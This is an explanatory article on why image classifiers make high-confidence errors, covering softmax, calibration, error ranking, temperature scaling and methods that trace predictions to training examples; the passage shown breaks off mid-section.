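# Confident but wrong: what training examples reveal about high-confidence errors

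## Confidence, calibration and explanation by example

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and ship. It also outputs a probability for every class, and people commonly read the largest as its confidence. High-confidence answers are usually right, but sometimes the classifier gives a wrong answer with a probability close to 1.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog" with probability 0.99, but the most similar picture in its training data shows a cat. Confusing cats with dogs is a common error. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 other pictures. It labelled 92.92% of them correctly. Of its 708 errors, 66 were cats labelled as dogs and 67 were dogs labelled as cats, the two most common mix-ups.

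### From a picture to a probability

A classifier learns from training examples, each a picture with a label that names its class. Gogulapati used 45,000 of them. The classifier is a neural network, a long calculation with adjustable numbers (about 11 million here), and training changes those numbers little by little until the outputs agree with the labels.

The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels. The list that a picture produces at a given layer is its representation at that layer. In Gogulapati's network, the last representation before the output has 512 numbers. Pictures that the network processes similarly have representations that lie close together, and in a search like the one above, the "most similar" pictures are usually those with the closest representations.

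The final layer turns the 512 numbers into ten, one for each class, by taking a different weighted sum for each. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. A function called softmax makes the conversion. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 7 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for ship, the exponentials are about 1,097, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities come out at 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding 100 to all three changes nothing. With two classes, a lead of 4.6 is enough for a probability of 0.99.

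From here on, confidence means the largest softmax probability. Gogulapati's network reduces a representation of 512 numbers to ten and then to one, so pictures with quite different representations can have the same confidence. The representation could therefore, at least in principle, contain information about an error that the confidence does not.

### Calibration and error ranking

Accuracy on a test set measures how often a classifier is right. Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that it does not identify which predictions deserve trust. Confidence is the standard tool for that. It serves two separate purposes and can succeed or fail at each.

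One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy on average over many predictions. Among all the predictions with confidence 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier gets 80% right, and the same holds at every other level. Since few predictions share exactly the same confidence, researchers group them into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

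Here $n$ is the total number of predictions, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and the other two terms are the accuracy and mean confidence within that bin. Gogulapati's classifier was overconfident on a separate set of 1,000 pictures, with a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found several newer image models underconfident rather than overconfident on pictures like those they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single fitted constant, cut the error to 0.016. So poor calibration is often easy to fix on familiar data, but the fix may fail under a distribution shift, when the data met in use differ from the training data. On heavily corrupted pictures, temperature scaling raised the calibration error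 of another model, EVA, by 0.034.

The other use of a confidence score is error ranking, which means placing correct predictions above wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. A calibrated score can fail at this completely, as a small example shows.

If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.99 and 10 are wrong, its accuracy is also 0.99, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the wrong predictions have the same confidence as the right ones, so confidence can't be used to tell them apart. Anyone looking for the errors must check all 1,000 predictions or pick some at random. Perfect calibration requires those 10 errors, because with only two the classifier would be underconfident.

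Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a classifier of any accuracy can bring its expected calibration error to zero by using its overall accuracy as the confidence for every prediction. Gogulapati's classifier could have given all 10,000 test pictures a confidence of 0.9292. It would then have been perfectly calibrated, but the confidence would not have helped with any particular picture. Conversely, if a classifier that is right 99% of the time gave every correct prediction a confidence of 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, the ranking would be perfect but the numbers would be useless as probabilities.

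The usual measure of error ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct predictions have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two wrong ones have 0.97 and 0.60. The 0.99 is higher than both wrong predictions' confidences, while the 0.95 and the 0.80 are each higher only than the 0.60. The correct prediction therefore has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Each tied pair counts as half, so the 1,000 predictions at 0.99 score exactly 0.5.

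Real confidence does far better than that. Although the model was overconfident, Gogulapati measured an AUROC of 0.923 for its confidence, in a single training run on a single dataset.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain why better calibration mostly does not improve the ranking. A correction that maps each confidence to a new value while keeping the order also keeps the errors in that order. Kalita and Singh describe temperature scaling as leaving the ranking unchanged, but this is strictly true only with two classes. For example, a picture with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79, and one with logits 1.2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.77. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes the confidences to 0.58 and 0.64, which reverses their order. Such swaps have little effect, though. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on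 CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 classes, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but hardly changed how well the classifier sorted its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Accepting some predictions and referring the rest

Error ranking matters most in selective classification, where a system accepts some predictions and refers the rest to a person. The operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and the system accepts a prediction if its score is at least $\tau$. The share of predictions it accepts is its coverage. Lowering the threshold saves human work but lets more errors through.

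Gogulapati's counts show the exchange when confidence is the score:

| Coverage | Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 283 | 3.14% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% |

Referring the least confident fifth of the pictures removes 610 of the 708 errors, a good result for a score the classifier computes anyway. Rabanser and Papernot propose a stricter comparison, against an ideal selective classifier that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. With 9,292 correct predictions available, the ideal classifier would accept no errors at 80% coverage, or even at 90%. The actual classifier accepts 98 errors at 80% coverage, ranking them above some 1,390 correct predictions that it would refer.

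A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction whose confidence is above the system's threshold for accepting predictions, so the number of these errors depends on the threshold. In a test of a compressed 120-class plant-health model, *CropCop* (2026) reports 82 wrong predictions with confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. These counts come from one model on one fixed test set, so they don't establish that 0.999 is a safe threshold in general. Another model may make many errors with confidence above 0.999.

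High-confidence errors are a problem less because of their number than because nobody reviews them. When a wrong prediction falls below the confidence threshold, a person looks at the image and has a chance to correct it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe high-confidence errors as propagating silently into use, because deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically. Records of corrected cases don't reveal these errors either, since they include only the cases the system referred for review. The errors are therefore treated as correct results unless someone audits a sample of the accepted predictions or the consequences come to light.

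### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Example attribution scores each training example by its relevance to one prediction. Some methods score an example by how close its representation is to that of the new picture. Others estimate how the prediction would change if the example had been left out of training. Both kinds of method produce a ranked list of training pictures with their labels, and the attributed class is the class of the highest-scoring pictures. In the opening case, the predicted class is dog, while the true class and the attributed class are both cat.

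A more familiar kind of explanation attributes the prediction to features of the input. For the misread cat it might be a heat map over the photograph, marking the ears and muzzle as the pixels that did most to raise the dog logit. Mucsányi and colleagues express the difference by writing a prediction as a function of two things:

$$Y = \mathrm{Model}\bigl(X;\ \theta(z_1, \dots, z_n)\bigr)$$

$X$ is the new picture, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, which depend on the training examples $z_1$ to $z_n$. A heat map holds $\theta$ fixed and shows which parts of $X$ influenced the answer, while example attribution shows which training examples did. If the network answered "dog" because several cats in the training set were labeled "dog", the heat map would still show ears and a muzzle, and only checking the training examples could reveal the bad labels.

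When a classifier is in use, nobody yet knows the true class, so an automatic check can compare only the predicted class with the attributed one. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, used a similar comparison to flag a prediction as suspect when examples of another class lie considerably nearer to the new picture than examples of the predicted class. A mismatch doesn't by itself prove the prediction wrong, because a correctly classified dog may resemble a cat in the training set, or the attribution method may have picked the wrong examples.

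The training examples behind a prediction can help find confident errors only if they carry information about correctness that the confidence lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among the 1,000 predictions at 0.99, the attributed class differs from the predicted class for 8 of the 10 wrong predictions and 20 of the 990 right ones. A reviewer who checks those 28 cases finds 8 errors, where 28 cases drawn at random would usually contain none, and only 2 errors remain among the other 972. No confidence threshold could separate these cases, because all 1,000 predictions have the same confidence. If mismatches were equally common among right and wrong predictions, the training examples would not help the reviewer find errors.

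## Why a wrong answer can receive a high probability

A model can assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer even when its software works correctly. Softmax, the layers before it and the training procedure can each contribute, and a single error may have several of these causes.

### Softmax compares the classes only with one another

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Extremely low logits of −93, −98 and −100 for dog, cat and ship therefore give dog the same probability, 0.992, as the earlier logits of 7, 2 and 0. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes in a proof that the probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant, so it is impossible to tell from the probabilities how high the logits were.

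A classifier whose only classes are dog, cat and ship has to divide all the probability among those three, even when the photograph shows a fox. If the fox looks much more like a dog than like a cat or a ship, dog may well get 0.99. That probability means that dog fits much better than the other two classes, but dog can still be a poor fit.

One remedy is to have softmax compare the logits with a fixed value. Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026), in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, describe a variant called Inhibited Softmax, which adds a constant input to represent the network's uncertainty. If that input is a fourth logit fixed at 0, the picture with logits 7, 2 and 0 still has a dog probability of about 0.99, but for the picture with logits near −100, almost all the probability goes to the fourth entry.

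An extra option does not always prevent a confident error, though. Jiwani and colleagues built a program that reads clinical notes and labels each word as the beginning of a biomarker, the continuation of one, or "other". In breast cancer notes, "ER" usually means the biomarker estrogen receptor. In a note about a patient with chest pain "admitted to ER", it meant emergency room, so the right label was "other". The program gave "other" a probability of 0.001 and biomarker 0.999.

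### Longer representations give higher confidence

The weighted sum behind each logit usually includes an added constant, called a bias. Without biases, doubling every number in the representation doubles every logit. For example, logits of 8, 2 and 1 become 16, 4 and 2. Their proportions stay the same, but softmax depends on the differences between them, which double, so the confidence rises from 0.997 to 0.99999.

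Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, separate the two ingredients by writing the logit of class $k$ as

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $h$ is the representation, $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. The angles show which class the representation points toward. The length $\lVert h\rVert$ multiplies all the logits alike. A long representation that points only roughly toward dog can therefore have the same confidence as a shorter one that points straight at it.

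Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input drives the probability of one class toward 1 in networks built from weighted sums and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If all the pixel values of a picture are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the picture eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on each logit equals $\alpha$ times a slope, plus a constant. The logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a gap that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the probability of its class approaches 1. This fails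 only when slopes are exactly tied, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

Hein and colleagues then multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real pictures have a limited range of pixel values, and most of the scaled images fell outside it, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. But even after the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range, every network they had trained in the ordinary way gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

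Pearce and colleagues object that unfamiliar pictures rarely differ from the training pictures by magnification. The late layers of a network respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and a picture of something else tends to contain few of these features, or an odd combination of them. Its representation is then usually shorter, and the network's confidence lower. To test this, they trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

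Hein and colleagues' averages only partly fit this account. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test pictures and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The second figure is lower, as Pearce and colleagues would expect, but still high for pictures the network cannot classify correctly. Training that penalised high confidence on noise reduced the mean confidence on house numbers to 0.263. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which are photographs much like the training ones, the mean was 0.764 with or without that penalty. Unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data seem to be the harder problem, and they are closer to the ordinary case of a cat with strongly dog-like features.

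### Confidence responds to one direction at a time

A short calculation shows how much variation the network leaves out when it reduces a representation to a single confidence. Let $i$ be the predicted class, so that the confidence is $p_i$. If the logit of class $j$ changes slightly, $p_i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $j$ is the predicted class and 0 otherwise. Raising the predicted class's own logit raises the confidence, and raising any other logit lowers it. Each logit in turn depends on the representation through its weights $w_j$, so the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in the representation:

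$$\nabla_h\, p_i = \sum_j p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j)\,w_j = p_i\sum_j p_j\,(w_i - w_j)$$

The result is a single vector, $g$. Moving the representation by a small step $\Delta h$ changes the confidence by about $g\cdot\Delta h$, which is zero when the step is at right angles to $g$. In a space of $D$ dimensions, $D-1$ independent directions are at right angles to $g$, so small steps along any of them leave the confidence unchanged to first order. Shin and Kim count 767 such directions for ViT-B/16, a widely used image model with 768 numbers in its last representation.

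A toy network shows how the output layer can lose information. Suppose the network represents each picture with three numbers. The dog logit equals the first number, the cat logit equals the second, and the output layer gives the third no weight. A picture with representation (3, 0, 0) has a dog logit of 3 and a cat logit of 0, so the network classifies it as a dog with a confidence of 0.953. A picture with representation (3, 0, 50) has the same logits and therefore the same confidence. If the training dogs lie around (3, 0, 0) and the training cats around (0, 3, 50), this second picture is about 4 units from the cats and 50 from the dogs. The network confidently classifies it as a dog even though its nearest training examples are cats.

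The toy example is exaggerated, because training would normally put weight on a number that separated cats from dogs so cleanly. Shin and Kim likewise expect training to concentrate the differences between classes in the directions that the output layer uses. The rest of the representation may have little to do with the class or with whether the answer is right.

The count of 767 also holds only for small steps. For example, if a network's representation is its three logits, the confidence at (3, 0, 0) is 0.909. Raising the second logit and lowering the third by the same amount is a step at right angles to $g$. If that amount is 0.1, the confidence stays at 0.909, but if it is 2, the confidence drops to 0.727 because the direction of $g$ changes along the way. The direction of $g$ also differs from picture to picture, so no fixed set of 767 directions is irrelevant to confidence everywhere.

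In some networks, the representation can change in certain directions without changing the probabilities. Gogulapati's network has a representation of 512 numbers and ten classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between the ten logits, and nine differences determine all the others, so at least 503 independent directions have no effect on the probabilities, however far the representation moves along them. ViT-B/16, as Shin and Kim used it, has 1,000 classes, more than its 768 dimensions, so its output layer can in principle respond to every direction. That network instead loses information when it reduces 1,000 logits to one confidence.

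Neither count measures useful information. Shin and Kim point out that a signal must vary in directions that confidence misses if it is to add information, but that such variation doesn't guarantee it will. They then built an error detector from this variation, and only tests like theirs can show how much useful information it contains. The clinical notes give a small example of useful evidence outside the confidence. The confidence for "ER" was practically the same whether it meant the biomarker or the emergency room, but neighbouring words, such as "positive" and "carcinoma", got slightly raised biomarker probabilities only when it meant the biomarker.

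### Different pictures can share a representation

In the toy network, the representation still contained the evidence that the output layer left out, but sometimes the evidence is lost before the output layer. A network compresses a picture through many layers, and two quite different pictures can end up with nearly identical representations. The output layer must then give them nearly identical probabilities. If one picture shows a typical dog and the other an unusual cat, the network labels both "dog" with about the same confidence.

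Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this overlap matters for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. They trained a network on each of five small image collections in turn, treating the other four as unfamiliar. They then compared two scores. The first was the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes and is closely related to confidence. The second estimated how densely the training pictures' representations were packed around the new picture's representation.

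The softmax score had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and the density score had 92.6%. The researchers attributed this 4.2-point difference mostly to unfamiliar pictures that fall in regions where softmax gives high confidence despite a lack of training pictures. They attributed the 7.4 points between the density score and a perfect score to overlap. The share attributed to overlap was 10.7 points for the network trained on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 for the one trained on CIFAR-100.

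These shares depend on how good the density estimate is, because any weakness in it counts as overlap. Encouragingly, networks first trained on a large general collection of photographs showed almost no overlap, but those tests also used a different architecture and different collections (including satellite images, pets and flowers), which may have been easier to tell apart. None of these figures measure how often a network places a picture of a cat among pictures of dogs, because the unfamiliar pictures came from other collections.

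Whether evidence is lost or overlapping affects what a search of the training examples can reveal. Searching for the nearest representations can expose the toy network's error, because the picture lies near the cats. But if an unusual cat's representation lies in the middle of the dogs, the nearest examples are dogs too, so their labels match the wrong answer and the search doesn't expose the error.

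### Training keeps widening the margins

Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one training picture is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the labelled class $y$. With two classes this equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the labelled class's logit minus the other class's logit. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a margin of 4 gives 0.018, and a margin of 8 gives 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so even a picture that the network already classifies correctly pushes it slightly toward a larger margin.

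Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove a related result about multiplying all the logits for a set of pictures by one common factor. If the network misclassifies even one picture, some finite factor minimises the average loss, because the loss on that picture keeps growing as the factor increases. If the network classifies every picture correctly, the average loss keeps falling however large the factor gets. A large network can classify nearly every training picture correctly while still making errors on new ones.

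Gogulapati's network shows the effect. Its final training loss was 0.0068, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.993 for the labelled class. On the test set the same loss was 0.379, more than 50 times as large. The training pictures had almost no errors left to hold the logits down, and the large margins carried over to new pictures, including ones that the network got wrong. (The same pressure applies to a training picture with the wrong label, which pushes up the margin of the wrong class.)

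Gogulapati's averages can be used to calculate a lower limit on how confident the errors were. On the separate set of 1,000 pictures mentioned earlier, the mean confidence was 0.981, so the confidences fell short of 1 by a total of 19. The set contained 76 errors. If these accounted for the entire shortfall, each would fall short by 0.25 on average. The wrong answers therefore had a mean confidence of at least 0.75, and probably more, because some correct answers must also have fallen short.

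Overfitting, meaning a closer fit to the training pictures than to new ones, is thus a natural but incomplete explanation for overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro cite theoretical work on simpler models in which calibration worsens and then improves, or the reverse, as the number of adjustable values grows. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also counteracts the growth of logits. Some classifiers are underconfident, like the image models described earlier. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), a benchmark of 84 classifiers, linked underconfidence to the largest gains from adjusting the confidence score after training.

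Recent measurements vary just as widely. Kalita and Singh tested 28 combinations of model and dataset in which only the output layer was trained on the new task. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.008 to 0.018 on CIFAR-10 but from 0.115 to 0.167 on retinal scans, where accuracy was also much lower, at 57% to 66%. The mix of classes may have contributed. Healthy retinas made up 47% of the training scans but only a quarter of the test scans, which were split evenly among four classes, and classifiers tend to give higher probabilities to classes that were common in training.

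According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers) and step-by-step reasoning can both make their calibration worse.

A model can also make confident errors without being overconfident. In a typical run, Kalita and Singh found that 15 of about 600 predictions with confidence of at least 0.90 were wrong, an error rate of only 2.5%.

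### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling, the most popular correction for overconfidence, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, $T$. With $T=2$, logits of 7, 2 and 0 become 3.5, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.992 to 0.899. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence.

To choose $T$, engineers run the classifier on labelled pictures that it didn't train on and take the value with the lowest cross-entropy loss. The classifier usually gets some of these pictures wrong, so the best value is finite and easy to compute. Mattei and Loureiro show that at this value, the average loss equals the loss one would expect if the adjusted probabilities were true. If a small set happens to contain no errors, the best temperature is zero, which would turn every confidence into 1. Engineers can prevent this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

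Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays largest and the predicted class never changes. It can change the probability of a wrong answer but can't correct the answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that preserves every prediction. Adjustments with a separate weight for each pair of classes are more flexible, but they can change answers and lower accuracy.

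The formula for the confidence shows why Kalita and Singh's statement about an unchanged error ranking is exact only for two classes. If $d_j$ is the amount by which the logit of class $j$ trails the largest one, then

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. With two classes the sum has a single term. The picture with the larger gap then has the higher confidence at every temperature, and the order can't change. With more classes, the total depends on how the gaps are distributed, and a change of temperature affects close rivals and distant ones differently.

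*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others. A's top probability is higher at first, but at a temperature of 0.3 it is 0.594 and B's is 0.771. B overtakes A because its three lower probabilities all shrink quickly, while A's second-highest stays close to its highest. Temperature scaling does preserve the order of the classes within a single image, which is probably why people believe it also preserves the ranking of images by confidence.

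In Kalita and Singh's results for networks with convolutional layers, scaling barely changed the average AUROC. It stayed the same to three decimal places on three datasets and rose from 0.950 to 0.951 on the fourth. Rabanser and Papernot cite other work that found small but real improvements. They conclude that larger improvements need a score that uses more information about each picture, such as its representation or the answers of several separately trained networks.

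Dividing the logits by a temperature can break ties caused by rounding. When one logit leads by a wide enough margin, the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so all such predictions tie. Pearce and colleagues divided the logits by 10 to separate them. This did not change AUROC for their networks trained from scratch, and raised it by 0.3 points on average for their pretrained networks.

Temperature scaling doesn't address the other causes of confident errors. Softmax still compares only the listed classes after the logits are divided by $T$. A fixed temperature can't prevent overconfidence far from the data, because a large enough $\alpha$ in Hein and colleagues' construction outweighs any $T$. The toy pictures at (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 50) have identical logits, so they get the same confidence at every temperature, even though their representations are 50 units apart.

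## How a prediction is traced back to training examples

Researchers use the term "example attribution" for finding the training pictures that the network represents most like the new one, those whose contributions add up to the new picture's score, or those whose removal would change the answer if the network were trained again. These can be different pictures for the same prediction, but researchers don't always distinguish between them. For example, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, puts a method that splits up a score and a method that estimates the effect of removal under the same heading, "influential examples".

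A made-up classifier with only four training pictures shows how a prediction can be split into contributions from individual training examples. To compute the dog logit of a new picture, the classifier multiplies the new picture's similarity to each training picture by a fixed weight and adds up the four results.

| Training picture | Similarity to the new picture | Weight for dog | Contribution to the dog logit |
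|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 0.8 | +10 | +8 |
| Dog B | 0.6 | +10 | +6 |
| Cat A | 0.9 | −10 | −9 |
| Cat B | 0.2 | −10 | −2 |

The dog logit is 3. The weights for cat are the same with the signs reversed, so the cat logit is −3. The difference of 6 gives dog a confidence of 99.75%.

The most similar training picture is cat A. It also makes the largest contribution in absolute value, but that contribution counts against dog. The strongest support for dog comes from dog A. If the weights stay fixed, deleting either dog picture changes the answer to cat, while deleting cat A only raises the dog logit to 12. The attributed class is therefore cat if we rank the pictures by similarity or absolute contribution, and dog if we rank them by support for the answer or the effect of deletion.

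### The most similar examples

A search for similar examples needs little more than the trained network. An engineer runs every training picture through it once, stores the representations at a chosen layer, and compares the new picture's representation $h$ with each stored $h_i$. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h, h_i) = \frac{h\cdot h_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

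Cosine similarity equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. A longer representation raises the model's confidence, so a search by cosine similarity does not account for one thing that can make a wrong answer confident.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) use similar training examples to make the prediction itself. Their method, EBE-DNN, keeps the trained network up to a chosen layer and replaces the later layers with a vote. It finds the $k$ training pictures with the highest cosine similarity to the input and outputs their most common label. Each of these pictures has a weight of $1/k$ and every other training picture has a weight of zero, so with $k=10$, the prediction depends on only ten pictures.

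Dong and colleagues tried this at each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a widely used image network. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the vote was most accurate at the middle layers, where it beat the network. The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of $k$.

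The neighbours of one automobile picture changed from layer to layer. In the earliest layers they mostly shared its blue and white colours. In the middle layers they shared the shape of the hood and the position of the headlights, and in the deepest layers some shared little more than being vehicles with wheels. At layer 15 they came from several classes. If the search uses an early layer, a neighbour from another class may therefore have been selected only because its background colour is similar.

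The EBE-DNN paper contains no example of a confident error. Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with a cat and an automobile whose neighbours fit the correct class. They measure only accuracy, and don't report the network's confidence or how the vote turns out on the pictures that the network gets wrong. Equal accuracy doesn't show how the vote turns out on those pictures, because two classifiers that are each right on 93% of the pictures can still disagree on as many as 14% of them.

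EBE-DNN answers with the majority label among the neighbours, so its answer always matches their vote. The vote can differ only from the original network's output, and error tests such as the one by Jiang and colleagues are based on comparing the two.

### The examples that add up to a logit

To explain why the dog logit in the four-picture example is 3, we need a weight for each training picture as well as its similarity. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) showed in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that training itself determines the pictures' weights if it includes a penalty on large weights in the output layer.

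Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples plus $\lambda\lVert w_k\rVert^2$ for each class $k$, where $w_k$ is the list of output weights for that class. When training has settled, a small change in $w_k$ no longer changes the total, so its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{ik}}\,h_i + 2\lambda w_k = 0$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ and $z_{ik}$ is its logit for class $k$. Solving for $w_k$ gives a weighted sum of the training representations, and multiplying by the new picture's representation $h$ gives its logit:

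$$z_k = w_k\cdot h = \sum_i \alpha_{ik}\,(h_i\cdot h), \qquad \alpha_{ik} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{ik}}$$

Each term is one training example's contribution, which is a weight times a similarity. Yeh and colleagues call the examples with large contributions representer points. Those with positive contributions are excitatory and raise the logit, while those with negative contributions are inhibitory and lower it.

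With the cross-entropy loss, the derivative that determines the weight is the probability the network gives to class $k$, minus 1 if the example has that label. A training picture labelled "dog" therefore has a positive weight for the dog logit, even if it is a mislabelled cat, and every other picture has a negative one. The size of the weight depends on how far the network's probability is from the label's 1 or 0. A training dog that the network calls a dog with probability 0.9 has a hundred times the weight of one with probability 0.999. The pictures with the largest contributions thus tend to be both similar to the new picture and hard to fit.

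Most existing networks were not trained in exactly this way, so Yeh and colleagues refit only the output layer, with the penalty, until its probabilities match those of the original network. They then compute the weights from the refitted layer, using the original network's probabilities in place of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took less than a minute, and the probabilities rebuilt from the training examples had a correlation of almost 1 with the real ones.

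Yeh and colleagues also used representer points to study errors on animal photographs. Of 181 test pictures of antelopes, the network misclassified 15, and it called 12 of those deer. For all 12, the same four training pictures were among those that most lowered the antelope logit. Some of the four were labeled "zebra" or "elephant" but also contained antelopes. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear with larger animals. Retraining without the four pictures would test this explanation. If it is right, the errors came partly from examples that lowered the score for the correct class, and a list of the pictures supporting "deer" would miss those examples.

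### A surrogate for the whole network

Representer points start from the last representation and so can't show what earlier layers contributed. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead built a surrogate, a simpler model that is meant to behave like the network and whose answers are easy to take apart. It uses a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that gives a similarity for any two inputs. The surrogate's logit for class $c$ is

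$$\tilde z_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x, x_i) + b_c$$

where $x$ is the new picture, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the training pictures, $W_{c,i}$ is the weight of picture $i$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The contribution of one training picture is its weight times its similarity, plus an equal share of the constant:

$$A_c(x, x_i) = W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x, x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N}$$

Each training picture's contribution includes an equal share of the constant, so that the contributions of all the training pictures add up to exactly the surrogate's logit. The four-picture classifier is a surrogate of this kind with a constant of zero. If its constant for dog were 2, each of the four pictures would contribute another 0.5 to the dog logit.

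What makes the surrogate resemble a particular network is the kernel. For each picture, Engel and colleagues compute the gradient $g^c(x)$, a list of how fast the logit of class $c$ would change if each adjustable number in the network changed slightly. Two pictures are similar if the same changes to the network would move their logits in the same way:

$$\kappa(x_i, x_j) = \frac{\sum_c g^c(x_i)\cdot g^c(x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g^c(x_i)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g^c(x_j)\rVert^2}}$$

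Like cosine similarity, this equals 1 for two identical pictures. It draws on every layer, because the adjustable numbers come from every layer.

To build the surrogate, one computes the kernel for every pair of training pictures, then fits the weights and constants to the training labels with the cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and ten classes, the surrogate has 500,000 weights. For a new picture, one computes its similarity to each of the 50,000 training pictures. No step requires the new picture's true class, so the method also works on a classifier in use.

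Computing the kernel for ResNet18 took 389 hours on one graphics processor. Compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers by random projection cut this to a little over an hour, with some loss of fidelity.

### How closely the surrogate follows the network

The contributions explain the surrogate, and they explain the network only as far as the two agree. To measure this, Engel and colleagues took the probability that each model gave to the correct class and computed Kendall's rank correlation over the test set:

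$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs compared}}$$

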